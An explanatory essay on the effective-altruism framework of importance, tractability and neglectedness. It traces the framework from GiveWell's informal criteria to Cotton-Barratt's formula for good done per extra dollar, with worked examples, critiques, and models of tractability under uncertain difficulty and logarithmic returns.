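# Importance, tractability and neglectedness as a formula for the good done per extra dollar

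## The three informal criteria and why they needed exact definitions

The importance, tractability and neglectedness framework is a method for comparing world problems, such as malaria, factory farming or climate change, to decide where to put money or work. Its users rate each problem by how big it is, how easy it is to make progress on and how few others already work on it. The method comes from effective altruism, a movement of donors, researchers and charities who try to do as much good as they can. Grantmakers use it to choose which fields to fund, and 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, uses it to compare the problems its readers might work on. People can apply it loosely, as a checklist of three questions, or exactly, as a formula that multiplies three quantities to give the good done by one more dollar.

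Both forms help a donor with a dollar to give, or a graduate with a year to spend, choose which of several problems to put it towards. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* defines the quantity to estimate as the expected good done per unit of resources, where the unit may be a dollar or a year of labour. "Expected" means averaged over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability.

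### The next dollar and the average dollar

The extra dollar is the next one added to what governments, foundations and volunteers already spend. Suppose donors have given a vaccination charity $10 million and the charity has saved 20,000 lives with it, at an average cost of $500 per life. The charity has already reached every child near a road, so another $1 million would go to remote valleys and save 200 lives, at $5,000 each. A donor who relies on the average will expect the gift to save ten times as many lives as it does.

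Let *G*(*R*) be the total good done when a problem receives *R* dollars a year. Average good per dollar is *G*(*R*)/*R*. Marginal good per dollar is the slope of *G*, d*G*/d*R*, which is the extra good from a small increase in resources divided by the size of that increase. If the slope falls as *R* grows, the problem has diminishing returns, and the next dollar does less good than the average dollar.

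*Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* illustrates the gap with an invented charity that researches rare diseases in puppies. The charity is rich and would pay for the research with or without a new gift, so the gift actually buys one more professional puppy cuddler.

Returns diminish because people tend to take the best opportunities first. Cotton-Barratt (2016), the Oxford researcher who devised the formula, explained this in a talk, using gold to represent whatever a person values. The first people to reach a goldfield pick nuggets off the ground. Later arrivals need shovels, and after them come big teams with heavy machinery, who still find gold but work harder for each ounce. Charities follow a similar order. According to 80,000 Hours' *How to choose which world problem to focus on*, Malaria Consortium sends its medicines first to the regions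 with the most malaria and the fewest drugs, so later donations go to places where they save fewer lives.

Mass immunisation of children is the standard example. 80,000 Hours considers it an extremely effective way to improve global health, but an unlikely top choice for a new donor because its effectiveness has already attracted vigorous support from governments and several large foundations, including the Gates Foundation. The organisation's career guide estimates that in the 2000s, a donor could have saved a life for roughly $300 (at 2025 prices) by paying to vaccinate more children in sub-Saharan Africa, while the cheapest life-saving programmes today cost around $3,000 a life. The present-day figure is for different programmes, such as those providing antimalarial medicines, so the comparison shows how much the best opportunity open to an ordinary donor has worsened, rather than diminishing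 returns within one programme. 80,000 Hours thinks that Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, and similar organisations have largely taken the earlier vaccination opportunity.

Vaccines work as well as they ever did, but an extra dollar for them now does less good because they already receive more funding. If large funders withdrew, an extra dollar would do more good again, even if nothing about the vaccines or the diseases had changed.

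Returns tend to diminish, but there are exceptions. For example, a large organisation can buy bednets in bulk, which a lone volunteer can't. 80,000 Hours says returns may increase inside organisations, or when fewer than about 100 people work on an issue, but expects them to diminish across broad problem areas.

### Karnofsky's criteria

The informal version of the framework grew out of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that Holden Karnofsky co-founded. GiveWell had looked for charities that were proven, cost-effective and able to absorb more money. Those criteria suit global health, where researchers can run randomised trials of a bednet or a pill, but they are of little use for choosing between immigration policy and basic science. GiveWell set up a new project, GiveWell Labs, to make that kind of decision. In *GiveWell Labs Update and Priority Causes*, Karnofsky (May 2012) described the project's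 main focus as "strategic cause selection".

A year later GiveWell (2013) explained why it had switched from comparing charities and single projects to comparing causes. It defined a cause roughly as a set of problems whose workers deal with one another and which take overlapping knowledge to evaluate. Its staff had found that they could not judge a project without knowing the field around it. When they tried to assess the Cochrane Collaboration, which reviews medical evidence, they had to survey who else funded such work before they could understand even the basics of its situation. So they asked of every cause what the problem was, what anyone could do about it, and who else was working on it. They wanted causes where philanthropic money was unusually scarce relative to the importance of the problem and the opportunities for progress.

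The criteria got their familiar names that summer. In Muehlhauser's (2013) interview, *Holden Karnofsky on Transparent Research Analyses*, Karnofsky said that "important, tractable, non-crowded causes" had replaced the older description of a good charity. He did not yet have a formula in mind. Karnofsky (2013) wrote in *GiveWell Labs Update (September 2013)* that he did not expect to formalise the decisions fully any time soon, and that explicit frameworks should not hold up work on causes that looked promising.

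Karnofsky defined the criteria more fully in May 2014, when GiveWell Labs was choosing areas of United States policy to work on. His *Narrowing down U.S. Policy Areas* defined importance as the humanitarian benefit of a small, medium or large policy victory. Tractability was the prospect of winning such a victory, given how firmly politics held the status quo in place. Crowdedness was the share of existing advocacy that pushed for similar goals, and whether it left gaps a new funder could fill.

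Karnofsky claimed little precision for any of the three criteria. He thought his team could sort issues by importance into enormous, reasonable and minor, but not much more finely than that. So he looked for causes that stood out on one criterion and did relatively well on the other two. A week later, *Potential U.S. Policy Focus Areas* applied this rule. Criminal justice reform stood out for tractability, because crime was falling, state budgets were tight and part of the political right had begun to favour fewer prisoners. Labour mobility, meaning easier migration from poor countries to rich ones, stood out for importance. Zoning reform and organ donation stood out for neglectedness, because almost nobody was working on them.

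### One fact, counted three times

The informal ratings of importance, tractability and neglectedness worked well enough for sorting a long list of causes. Combining them into a single verdict is a problem, because the three ratings are not independent.

When the three criteria are defined informally, an assessor can count the same fact three times. A disease that almost no one funds scores well on neglectedness. It may also score well on importance, because it is still widespread with nobody fighting it, and on tractability, because the cheap and promising treatments have not been tried yet. Each inference is reasonable on its own, but the assessor has used the small budget to raise all three scores.

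Double counting can cause large errors. Suppose two problems differ only in that one receives a tenth as much money, and that an extra dollar therefore does ten times as much good there. An assessor who rates that problem ten times higher for neglectedness, and then doubles its ratings for importance and tractability because it is neglected, will estimate that the dollar does forty times as much good. 80,000 Hours gives double counting as a reason for moving from the informal version to a quantitative one, though it still considers the informal version good enough for many situations.

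Karnofsky had noticed that his own definitions overlapped. He wrote that nobody can fully assess importance apart from tractability, because the size of a "victory" depends on what is possible, and that tractability in turn depends on crowdedness, because gaps in existing efforts are a reason to hope that a newcomer will change things. His treatment of American democracy shows the problem. Federal politics seemed to him deeply dysfunctional, and a huge problem by any measure. But he counted the likely effect of a reform as part of importance, and it was unclear to him that past attempts to reform the political system had done more good than harm, so he was uncertain how important the cause was. This is consistent with his definitions, since tractability covered only the chance of getting a reform passed. But a reader who takes tractability in the everyday sense, as how easily effort solves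 the problem, will mark the cause down again for the same doubt, so double counting can lower a cause's rating as well as raise it.

"Neglectedness" is the most ambiguous of the three terms. Cotton-Barratt preferred "uncrowdedness", because some people call an area neglected when they mean that it deserves more resources, which is what the analysis is supposed to determine. Published definitions differ on this point. 80,000 Hours asks how many people or dollars already go to the problem. Open Philanthropy, formerly GiveWell Labs, asked whether parts of a cause receive little support relative to their importance. *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)* defines the word as how much good an additional person would do, which is what all three criteria are meant to estimate together.

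The difference matters when someone multiplies the criteria together. If neglectedness is one divided by resources, then importance times neglectedness is importance divided by resources. But if neglectedness is importance divided by resources, the product contains importance squared, and a problem ten times as big is rated a hundred times as pressing, given the same resources.

Crowdedness also depends on how the assessor defines the problem. Labour mobility looked nearly uncrowded to Karnofsky as an anti-poverty cause, because he knew of no other philanthropist funding it for that reason, but it looked crowded as part of American immigration policy, which business groups, foundations and both parties were trying to influence. An assessor who measures the problem's size under one definition and its crowdedness under the other will get a number that doesn't describe the problem under either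 definition.

The informal version is nevertheless still in use. When Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, it still listed importance, neglectedness and tractability as its criteria for choosing causes, and described them as proxies for cost-effectiveness (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, has since written in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that the organization now gives tractability less weight than the other two, because opportunities come and go unexpectedly and some causes that looked hopeless have made progress.

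Careful users can avoid much of the overlap by drawing each rating from separate evidence, as Coefficient Giving did for lead poisoning. For importance, it cited about a million deaths a year, similar to the toll of malaria or tuberculosis. For neglectedness, it cited philanthropic spending of $10–15 million a year, less than 1% of what either of those diseases received. For tractability, it cited Bangladesh, where blood lead levels fell by roughly 30% after the food safety authority acted against contaminated turmeric. But the informal version has no rule for combining the ratings, so users can't tell whether a problem with twice the deaths and three times the budget is a better or worse place for the next dollar.

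### Absolute and marginal priority

The word "priority" is also confusing. Cotton-Barratt described two goldfields, one with a little gold that is very easy to get out and another with far more gold that takes more work. He would send the first person to the small field and the next ten to the large one.

Suppose the small field yields 8 ounces to its first digger and 1 ounce to each digger after that, while the large field yields 5 ounces to each of its first ten. If there are eleven diggers, the first should go to the small field, where the yield is 8 ounces instead of 5, and the other ten should go to the large field, where each gets 5 ounces instead of 1. The large field therefore has the higher absolute priority, meaning that it should get more effort in total. But the small field has the higher marginal priority until someone has dug there.

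Cotton-Barratt used the distinction to explain a claim that he knew would sound wrong, that climate change is not a high priority. Climate change may well deserve a very large share of the world's total spending, but it already receives a great deal, and the next dollar may do more on a problem with less funding. He added that the argument holds only while other problems are significantly shorter of resources, and that it does not apply to someone who has a much better way of making progress on climate change than the usual work in the field.

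Which kind of priority matters depends on who is choosing. Cotton-Barratt thought absolute priority was often the right notion for a society deciding how to divide its whole effort. Individuals and small groups add only a little to a total that others have mostly fixed, so marginal priority is the relevant notion for them. The formula measures only marginal priority, as the slope of the curve at the present level of spending. A steep slope doesn't show that a problem should receive more in total than other problems, or even that a second large gift would do as much good as the first.

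The EA Forum's encyclopaedia entry *ITN framework* dates Cotton-Barratt's quantitative version to late 2014, a few months after Karnofsky's policy posts. The faults of the informal version determine what an exact replacement must do. Its measure of scale must not change with the number of people working on the problem. Its measure of neglectedness must depend only on existing resources, not on a judgement about what the problem deserves. Tractability must cover the remaining factor, how the problem responds to added effort, in a form that allows a fair comparison between a field with a budget of $10 million and one with $10 billion. The product of the three must be the marginal good per dollar.

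## How the three factors multiply to good per extra dollar

The exact version of the framework writes each factor as a ratio:

(good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar) = good done / extra dollar

Scale is the good that comes from solving 1% of the problem. Tractability, which 80,000 Hours calls solvability, is the percentage of the problem that a 1% increase in resources would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar increases resources.

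The units cancel as they do when a driver multiplies dollars per gallon by gallons per mile to get dollars per mile. "% of problem solved" is the denominator of scale and the numerator of tractability, so multiplying the two leaves good done per 1% increase in resources. Multiplying that by neglectedness, which has "% increase in resources" as its numerator, leaves good done per extra dollar. Someone choosing a career can replace the dollar with a year of work throughout.

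These definitions make double counting less likely, since an assessor who rates a problem's scale higher because nobody funds it is misapplying the definition of scale.

### Deriving the formula with calculus

Let *I* be the good done by solving the whole problem, and let *p*(*r*) be the share of it that *r* dollars would solve, from 0 to 1. Total good at the present level of resources *R* is then *G*(*R*) = *I* *p*(*R*), and marginal good per dollar is the slope, *I* *p*′(*R*). Multiplying and dividing by *R* does not change its value:

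*I* *p*′(*R*) = *I* × [*R* *p*′(*R*)] × [1/*R*]

Here *I* is scale, *R* *p*′(*R*) is tractability and 1/*R* is neglectedness. The percentage version divides *I* by 100 to get the good per 1% solved and multiplies 1/*R* by 100, so the product is the same.

Tractability, the middle term, has no units. The slope *p*′(*R*) is a share of the problem per dollar, and multiplying it by *R* dollars leaves a pure number. Measuring the budget in cents instead makes *R* a hundred times larger and *p*′(*R*) a hundred times smaller, so tractability doesn't change. The same tractability figure can therefore describe both a field with $10 million and a field with $10 billion.

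Cotton-Barratt called tractability an elasticity, which is nearly right. An elasticity compares percentage changes in two quantities, whereas tractability counts the percentage points of the whole problem solved by a 1% increase in resources. Suppose past work has solved 20% of a problem and 1% more resources would bring the total to 20.1%. The elasticity of progress is 0.5, because 20.1 is 0.5% more than 20, but tractability is 0.1, because the total rises by 0.1 percentage points.

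The derivation assumes that solving each 1% of the problem is worth the same. Cotton-Barratt's version does not need this assumption, because he defined scale as the value of solving an extra 1%, which can change as work proceeds. Defining "1% solved" as 1% of the total good available also removes the need for the assumption. Each 1% is then worth the same by definition, and any unevenness is counted as a change in tractability.

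Solvability can be measured as a fraction of the whole problem or of the part that remains, as long as the assessor measures scale on the same basis. The 80,000 Hours article uses each definition once. If past work has already solved 60% of a problem, a tenth of the remainder is only 4% of the whole. An assessor who combined that tenth with the scale of the whole problem would overstate the good per dollar by a factor of 2.5.

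The identity holds for any smooth curve, so *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty*, a 2024 post on the EA Forum, calls it "assumption-free". The post adds that the identity therefore gives no information by itself about the prospects of future work. That information comes from the numbers an assessor puts in.

### A worked example

Suppose that solving a disease completely would be worth 10 million quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), each equal to one year of life in full health. Funders spend $100 million a year on the disease, and doubling that would solve 10% of the problem.

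- **Scale:** 10 million QALYs for the whole problem is 100,000 QALYs per 1% solved.
- **Tractability:** a 100% increase in resources solves 10%, which is 0.1% solved per 1% more resources.
- **Neglectedness:** one dollar is a hundred-millionth of the budget, which is 0.000001% more resources per dollar.

The product is 100,000 × 0.1 × 0.000001 = 0.01 QALY per dollar, or $100 per QALY. A direct calculation gives the same answer, since another $100 million would buy a tenth of 10 million QALYs, or 1 million at $100 each.

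If the budget were $10 million and tractability stayed the same, the cost would fall to $10 per QALY. Keeping tractability the same is a strong condition, because it means $10 million would solve the 10% that used to take $100 million.

Because the factors multiply, a problem that scores almost zero on one of them scores low overall. Cotton-Barratt said he would not spend an hour helping a bee, even if nobody else was helping it and the job was fairly easy, because the scale is so small. He also said he would not work on perpetual motion machines, even though they would be wonderful to have and almost nobody is building them, because the work would get nowhere.

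### A doubling and a marginal dollar

The example used a doubling to estimate the effect of a dollar, as 80,000 Hours does when it asks what fraction of a problem doubling the resources would solve. The result is the average good per dollar over the next $100 million. It equals the marginal good per dollar if each dollar in that range does the same amount of good.

With diminishing returns the first dollar does more. Suppose returns are logarithmic, meaning that every doubling solves the same further 10%. Then *p*(*r*) = *p*(*R*) + 0.1 × log₂(*r*/*R*), and its slope at *R* is 0.1/(*R* ln 2). Since ln 2 is about 0.69, the true marginal good is 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, times the figure from the doubling. The next dollar buys 0.0144 QALY, at about $69 per QALY. The cost then rises with the size of the gift:

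| Extra money | Share of problem solved | QALYs gained | Average cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.14% | 14,400 | $70 |
| $10 million | 1.4% | 138,000 | $73 |
| $100 million | 10% | 1,000,000 | $100 |
| $300 million | 20% | 2,000,000 | $150 |

For most purposes the correction is small. It cancels out when comparing two problems with logarithmic returns, because both figures are too low by the same factor. It does affect comparisons between the formula's output and a direct estimate for a particular charity, although a factor of 1.44 is minor beside the other uncertainties there.

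A threshold can cause a much larger error. Suppose a vaccine for the disease will deliver all 10 million QALYs once total spending reaches $150 million, and none before then. Doubling spending from $100 million to $200 million would solve the whole problem, so the calculation gives 0.1 QALY per dollar, or $10 per QALY. But a donor who adds $1 million achieves nothing unless others supply the remaining $49 million, so the true slope at $100 million is zero. The identity still holds, and the error comes from using the doubling to estimate the slope.

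*Against neglectedness*, a 2017 critique of 80,000 Hours' approach, makes this complaint about causes in which progress does little good until someone combines all the work at the end. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* works out the terms for such a cause. If "% solved" means the share of the necessary work, then scale is zero at every step before the last. If it means the share of the possible benefit, then scale is constant and tractability is zero until the last step. Neither definition matches what people ordinarily mean by an important or a tractable problem.

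The complaint is strongest when everyone knows where the threshold is. Usually they don't, so each extra dollar has a small chance of being the one that completes the work. 80,000 Hours uses expected value for such problems, so it scores a 10% chance of solving everything the same as a certain 10% reduction. That makes the average over a doubling of resources meaningful again. The next dollar may still do better or worse than that average, depending on how likely the threshold is to be close.

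Multiplying best guesses can also mislead when the factors are uncertain. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* illustrates this with two puzzles. One pays $1,000, but a solver has less than a 0.1% chance of finishing it in an hour. The other pays $1 and is almost certain to be solved. A coin toss decides which puzzle goes into a box. An hour's work on the puzzle in the box is worth less than $1 on average, because the large reward comes only with the puzzle that is almost impossible. Multiplying the average reward, about $500, by the average chance of success, about a half, gives $250 instead. Someone who thinks a problem is either huge and intractable or small and easy should therefore work out the product for each case and then average the products.

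### "Prospecting for Gold" and the formula's date

The three-term product is usually credited to Cotton-Barratt, and the dated record supports this, although the formula developed in stages. In *Estimating cost-effectiveness for problems of unknown difficulty* (December 2014), Cotton-Barratt derived a formula for the expected benefit to society of a dollar spent on research. The abstract likens it to the three-factor model that GiveWell and 80,000 Hours were using, and says it gives some mathematical meaning to tractability. The paper dealt with research problems rather than the comparison of causes in general.

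The informal version remained the usual one for some time. In January 2016, *The Important/Neglected/Tractable framework needs to be applied with care* (Wiblin, 2016) still described a "qualitative framework" for use when cost-effectiveness calculations were impractical. That November, *Prospecting for Gold* (Cotton-Barratt, 2016) presented the full product, written with derivatives, to an audience in Oxford.

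80,000 Hours followed a few months after the talk. In February 2017 it announced, in *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world's problems* (80,000 Hours, 2017), that it had replaced a qualitative score for solvability with the percentage of the problem that doubling resources would solve. 80,000 Hours describes its main article on the framework as mostly written in 2017, with some updates in October 2019, although the EA Forum's bibliography dates it to April 2016, before the talk.

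In the edited write-up of the talk, Cotton-Barratt calls the formula "mathematically trivial", since he had taken the value of a little extra work and added terms that cancel. An earlier draft of the write-up had him promising to show that the terms cancel. He corrected the editors in a comment, pointing out that this needs no argument. The claim that does need one is that the separate terms are easier to understand or estimate than their product.

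He believed that the factorisation broke the question into things that are easier to measure, but near the end of the talk he said this was less clear than the algebra, which he considered correct. His main evidence was that the terms loosely matched an informal framework that people already seemed to find helpful. This is weak evidence, because people can find a checklist helpful without being able to put reliable numbers on its items.

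### Whether the cancelling terms add anything

In the autumn of 2019, several critics took up the question that Cotton-Barratt had left open. John Halstead argued that the formula defeats its own purpose. People use the framework when they can't estimate cost-effectiveness directly, he said, but anyone who knows all three factors, as 80,000 Hours defines them, can already work out what an extra $1 million would achieve. He therefore questioned the need to calculate the factors separately.

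Halstead preferred to define tractability as the percentage of the problem solved per extra dollar, with neglectedness as one of several things that affect it. An assessor would rank problems by the ratio of their size to their existing resources, then judge whether other influences on tractability, such as political opposition, were strong enough to change the order. Halstead would skip the framework where a direct estimate was possible.

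The development economist Lant Pritchett directly estimated the return on spending on economists, without needing to estimate how neglected economics was. He assumed that the world employs 40,000 economists at $150,000 each, which comes to $300 billion over fifty years. China's change of economic strategy produced an extra $14 trillion of output. If all those economists together raised the chance of that change by only four percentage points, the expected gain was $560 billion, or $1.87 per dollar. By comparison, a well-tested anti-poverty programme returned about $1.72 per dollar.

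The example also shows the risk of leaving neglectedness out. It gives the average return on fifty years of economics, but a donor needs to know the return on the next economist, which could be far lower in a profession of 40,000. Halstead's better example is Jason Matheny's estimate that a $20 billion system for detecting and deflecting asteroids would do as much good as saving lives at $2.50 each. That estimate is for a specific purchase, so the size of the existing field matters much less.

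Michael Wiebe reached a similar position through the algebra. He thought the "% increase in resources" was artificial, since donors care about the effect of a dollar, and he merged tractability and neglectedness into a single term. In the notation above, [*R* *p*′(*R*)] × [1/*R*] simplifies to *p*′(*R*). An assessor then plots the good done by each successive dollar against total resources and reads off the value at the present budget, instead of multiplying by a separate factor for resources.

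A larger budget lowers the marginal good per dollar only if other things are equal. A crowded problem with a high curve can still be a better choice than a neglected one with a low curve, so it is a mistake to rule a problem out just because its budget is large, though people often do. Neglectedness stops mattering if returns are constant, because the curve is then flat and its height is the same at any budget. In the three-term formula, doubling the budget would then double tractability and halve neglectedness, so the product would stay the same.

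Defenders of the separate terms accept the algebra but reply that people estimate the parts better than the whole. In the worked example, another $100 would solve 0.00001% of the problem, and nobody has an intuition about whether that figure is reasonable. The claim that doubling the budget would solve 10% is easier to check, because an assessor can ask what the last doubling achieved and look up the budget separately. Halstead was not persuaded, because he thought both methods require a view of how much money it would take to solve the problem, and the rest is arithmetic on that number.

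Halstead is right that the split adds no information about a problem whose curve is already known, but it helps when the curve is unknown. The share of a problem solved per dollar can differ a thousandfold between two fields merely because one has a thousand times the budget, so a figure from one field is useless in the other. The share solved by a doubling is not measured per dollar, so it avoids that difference, and an assessor with little evidence about one problem can start from what doublings have achieved elsewhere. *Factoring cost-effectiveness* defends a different split, between the value of a cause and the quality of a particular project within it, on similar grounds: people are bad at comparing unlike things, so it helps to divide a comparison into parts that compare like with like.

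### The person whom nobody helps

Michael Plant criticized the formula at the other extreme, where resources fall to zero. His example assumes that helping any one poor person is as cost-effective as helping any other. Global poverty receives a great deal of money, so it looks crowded. But if P is a poor person who receives no aid, and "helping P" counts as a cause, that cause has no existing resources. It is therefore infinitely neglected, and ranks above every other problem when problems are ranked by size relative to resources. Yet by assumption, a dollar does no more good for P than for anyone else in poverty.

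Halstead, whose own method began with that ranking, answered that this was an edge case. He noted that economists' price elasticities also break down at zero but remain useful elsewhere. He accepted that the framework needs some restriction on what counts as a problem, but thought people could still meaningfully compare the size and neglectedness of problems such as malaria and diabetes.

The full formula is more defensible than the ranking because tractability falls as neglectedness rises. Suppose $1,000 would lift P out of poverty, with each dollar doing equal good. If P already receives $100, an extra dollar is a 1% increase, and doubling the funding solves 10% of the problem. If P receives only $1, an extra dollar is a 100% increase, but doubling the funding solves just 0.1%. In both cases, the next dollar solves 0.1% of P's poverty. If P receives nothing, the three-term version is undefined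 because there is no funding to double, but Wiebe's merged term, *p*′(0), still gives the right answer.

Plant's case does show how an assessor can go wrong by looking up the budget but guessing the tractability. If they assumed that doubling the budget for a problem usually solves 10% of it, and applied that to a person receiving $1, they would overestimate the good done by the next dollar a hundredfold.

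## Where a number for tractability comes from

An assessor can look up a problem's budget and estimate the harm it does, but nobody publishes how much of the problem doubling the resources would solve. For work that repeats a known task, such as handing out bednets, the assessor can estimate this from past costs, but those are little help with a vaccine that hasn't been invented. In a series of essays begun in 2014, Cotton-Barratt looked for a way to estimate tractability in such cases, where people don't know how much work remains, even to the nearest factor of ten.

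### A threshold that nobody knows

He supposed that a problem has a difficulty, *D*, which is the total spending needed to solve it. Spending less achieves nothing. Since nobody knows *D*, the assessor has to assign probabilities to a range of values. As a rough test of deep ignorance, he suggested that no tenfold range, such as $1 billion to $10 billion, should have more than a 30% chance of containing *D*.

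The simplest way to represent such ignorance is to spread belief evenly over orders of magnitude, which statisticians call a log-uniform distribution. *D* is then as likely to lie between $1 billion and $2 billion as between $2 billion and $4 billion. The distribution cannot extend indefinitely, so the assessor picks an upper limit, *y*.

Let *z* be the amount that funders have spent so far without success, which means that *D* is greater than *z*. Let *p* be the chance that *D* lies between *z* and *y*. (This *p* is a single number, unlike the curve *p*(*r*) used to derive the formula.) The chance that total spending of *r* will be enough, for any *r* between *z* and *y*, is then

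*p* × ln(*r*/*z*) / ln(*y*/*z*)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The slope of this curve at *r* = *z* is the chance that the next dollar solves the problem. It equals *k*/*z*, where

*k* = *p* / ln(*y*/*z*)

Suppose funders have spent $1 billion on a problem, and an assessor thinks there is an even chance of solving it by the time the total reaches $100 billion. Then *k* is 0.5/4.6, or about 0.11, and the next dollar has about a one in nine billion chance of being the one that solves the problem. Doubling the total to $2 billion has a 7.5% chance of success, and so does every later doubling up to $100 billion. This *k* is the formula's tractability when resources are measured by spending to date.

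Other ways of representing ignorance also put *z* in the denominator. Someone who has no idea even of the scale of the difficulty would use a Pareto distribution, a curve with a long tail of very large values. The chance per dollar is then α/*z*, where α sets the thickness of the tail. Cotton-Barratt thought people would find it easier to guess *y* than α. The Pareto version also implies that the problem is certainly soluble, whereas *p* allows for the possibility that it isn't.

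### From a chance of success to a benefit per dollar

If one funder doesn't solve a problem this year, someone will often solve it later, so an extra dollar usually buys an earlier solution. Cotton-Barratt therefore defined *B* as the benefit of having the solution one year sooner. A sole funder who spends a dollar now, instead of next year, adds *k*/*z* to the chance of having the solution this year. The expected benefit is *kB*/*z*, where *B* is scale, 1/*z* is neglectedness and *k* is tractability.

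He had not set out to reproduce the three-factor framework, and took the match as some evidence that the framework is robust. The evidence is modest, because the 1/*z* in the result comes from the choice to spread belief over orders of magnitude.

Most donors are not the only funders of a problem. Suppose other people's funding grows at a steady rate *f* and does not react to the donor's dollar. Total spending to date then stays one dollar higher until someone solves the problem. That extra dollar is worth *kB*/*z* in the first year and less in each later year, because the total grows at rate *f*. Its value over all years adds up to about *kB*/(*zf*).

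Steady growth also fixes the ratio between total and annual spending. If funding grows by 5% a year, the total to date is about twenty times the current annual budget. In general, *z* is about *R*/*f*, where *R* is annual spending, so *zf* is about *R* and the expected benefit per dollar is about *kB*/*R*. The growth rate cancels out, so an assessor needs only this year's budget, which is much easier to find than a historical total.

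Cotton-Barratt's example was nuclear fusion. He put annual spending at $5 billion, after adjusting a quick estimate of $1.5 billion upwards for contributions other than money. He guessed that working fusion would be worth $1,000 billion a year, a little over 1% of the world economy, and gave it a 50% chance of success by the time total spending reached 100 times its present level. So *k* is again 0.5/4.6, and

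0.11 × $1,000 billion / $5 billion ≈ $22

of benefit to society for each extra dollar. He thought this high enough to suggest that the world may be spending too little on fusion, and to justify a more careful calculation.

A hundredfold difference in the guess about how much work fusion needs changes the result only threefold. If the even chance came at 10 times present spending, the answer would be about $43, and if it came at 1,000 times, about $14. A tenfold error in *B*, which was also a guess, would change the result tenfold.

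The version with annual spending depends on these assumptions:

- Other funders do not change their spending in response to the extra dollar.
- The solution arrives all at once.
- The benefit in a given year does not depend on how long people have had the solution.
- Funding has grown at a constant, fairly low rate and will continue to do so.
- Belief about the difficulty is spread evenly over orders of magnitude between *z* and *y*.
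- The benefit has the same present value in every year, for example because it grows with the economy as fast as discounting shrinks it.

The calculation also leaves out a small gain, which is that the early dollar frees a later one for other uses when the solution comes. In the fusion example, this gain is worth about 9 cents if funding grows at the rate of interest and the freed dollar does 80% as much good as the donor's own.

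Cotton-Barratt guessed that in most cases the assumptions would make the answer wrong by no more than a factor of two or three. The first assumption is the hardest to check, because early work can attract other funders or persuade them that the field no longer needs their money. He also advised against using the simple version unless a solution within a decade or two is at least plausible.

### Why tractability may vary less than scale

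Two problems can easily differ ten-thousandfold in the number of people they affect or the money they receive. The logarithm shrinks differences in the resources they need. If one problem needs 10 times the resources spent so far and another needs 10,000 times, ln(*y*/*z*) is 2.3 for the first and 9.2 for the second, so their tractability differs by a factor of only four for the same *p*. Cotton-Barratt concluded that tractability may matter less than scale and neglectedness. He found this fortunate, because the amount of work a problem needs is the input that requires the most guesswork.

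He made two exceptions. A perpetual motion machine is probably impossible, so *p* and tractability are both close to zero. Sending people to other stars may be possible but is certain to be hard. The next dollar has no real chance of completing the work, so it is wrong to spread belief evenly starting at *z*. He added a correction factor, θ, for such cases. The conclusion therefore applies only to problems that might turn out to be easy, even if they might also turn out to be extremely hard.

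In 2022 Thomas Kwa turned this into a rule of thumb that most problems lie within a hundredfold range of tractability. He started from a problem that has a 10% chance of being solved if resources double. Under logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable gains 1% per doubling, so it would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, to reach 10%. Kwa thought most problems that are solvable in theory would do better than this. He thought that with 1,000 times the resources, humanity would have much more than a 10% chance of starting a colony on Mars or proving the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

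At the other end, one doubling would completely solve a problem ten times more tractable than the baseline. Such opportunities are rare among problems that are also large and neglected, so most problems should lie within a factor of ten of the baseline. If one problem is 300 times bigger than another, replying that the smaller one is 100 times more tractable is a strong claim, because it puts the two at opposite ends of the range.

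One of Kwa's examples, the Riemann hypothesis, has since been proved. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reported that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November 2026 that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines long, in a language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed the next day that it is correct. This fits Kwa's view that the problem was not hopelessly intractable, but it doesn't show how many doublings of effort the proof took, because AI changed how much mathematics a given budget could buy.

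Kwa allowed for exceptions much like Cotton-Barratt's. Some problems may be insoluble in theory, and no one knows how to approach others. Nobody researches teleportation, for example, because no one knows where to begin, even if the laws of physics permit it. Readers of his post disputed the lower end of the range, arguing that a student who has spent 100 hours on a mathematics problem and tried every technique they know may well have less than a 1% chance of solving it in the next 100. Kwa replied that it matters a lot whether the student can learn new material, and that people in real research fields usually can.

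### Testing the assumption of logarithmic returns

The hundredfold range depends on the assumption that returns are logarithmic. A single problem stays unsolved until spending reaches some threshold and is then fully solved, so the logarithmic curve describes expected progress when the assessor doesn't know where that threshold is. Cotton-Barratt argued that in a field with many separate problems, actual progress would be roughly logarithmic too.

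Suppose a field has ten problems that cost $1 million each to solve, ten that cost $10 million each and ten that cost $100 million each, and that all thirty are equally valuable to solve. If researchers solve the cheapest first, they spend $10 million on the first ten, $100 million on the next ten and $1 billion on the last ten. Each group of ten brings the same benefit but costs ten times as much as the one before.

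Returns are still roughly logarithmic even if researchers can't tell which problems are easy. Cotton-Barratt modelled a field that divides its effort equally among all its unsolved problems, each 5% harder than the one before. With 100 problems, the benefit of extra resources fell by a factor of 1.4 as total spending doubled from 1,000 units to 2,000. With 200 problems, it fell by a factor of 1.9. If returns were exactly logarithmic, it would fall by a factor of 2. He expected the logarithmic approximation to be worst near the beginning and end of a field, and to fail where one discovery is worth far more than all the others.

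*The law of logarithmic returns* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) draws evidence from drug approvals, the history of research, quality of life and experience curves, which track how an industry's costs fall as it gains experience. Scannell, writing for the OECD, reports that the number of new drugs approved in the United States per billion dollars of research, after inflation, fell about a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010. Logarithmic returns would produce that fall if cumulative spending had risen a hundredfold. But stricter regulation could also have made each drug more expensive, and the decline stopped around 2010, partly because companies turned to rarer diseases. The figures are good evidence of diminishing returns but weaker evidence that the returns were logarithmic.

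The rate at which returns diminish matters a great deal. Suppose the good done by the next dollar is proportional to *R*^(−η), where *R* is the budget and η (eta) measures that rate. With logarithmic returns, η = 1, so the next dollar does ten times as much good when the budget is a tenth the size.

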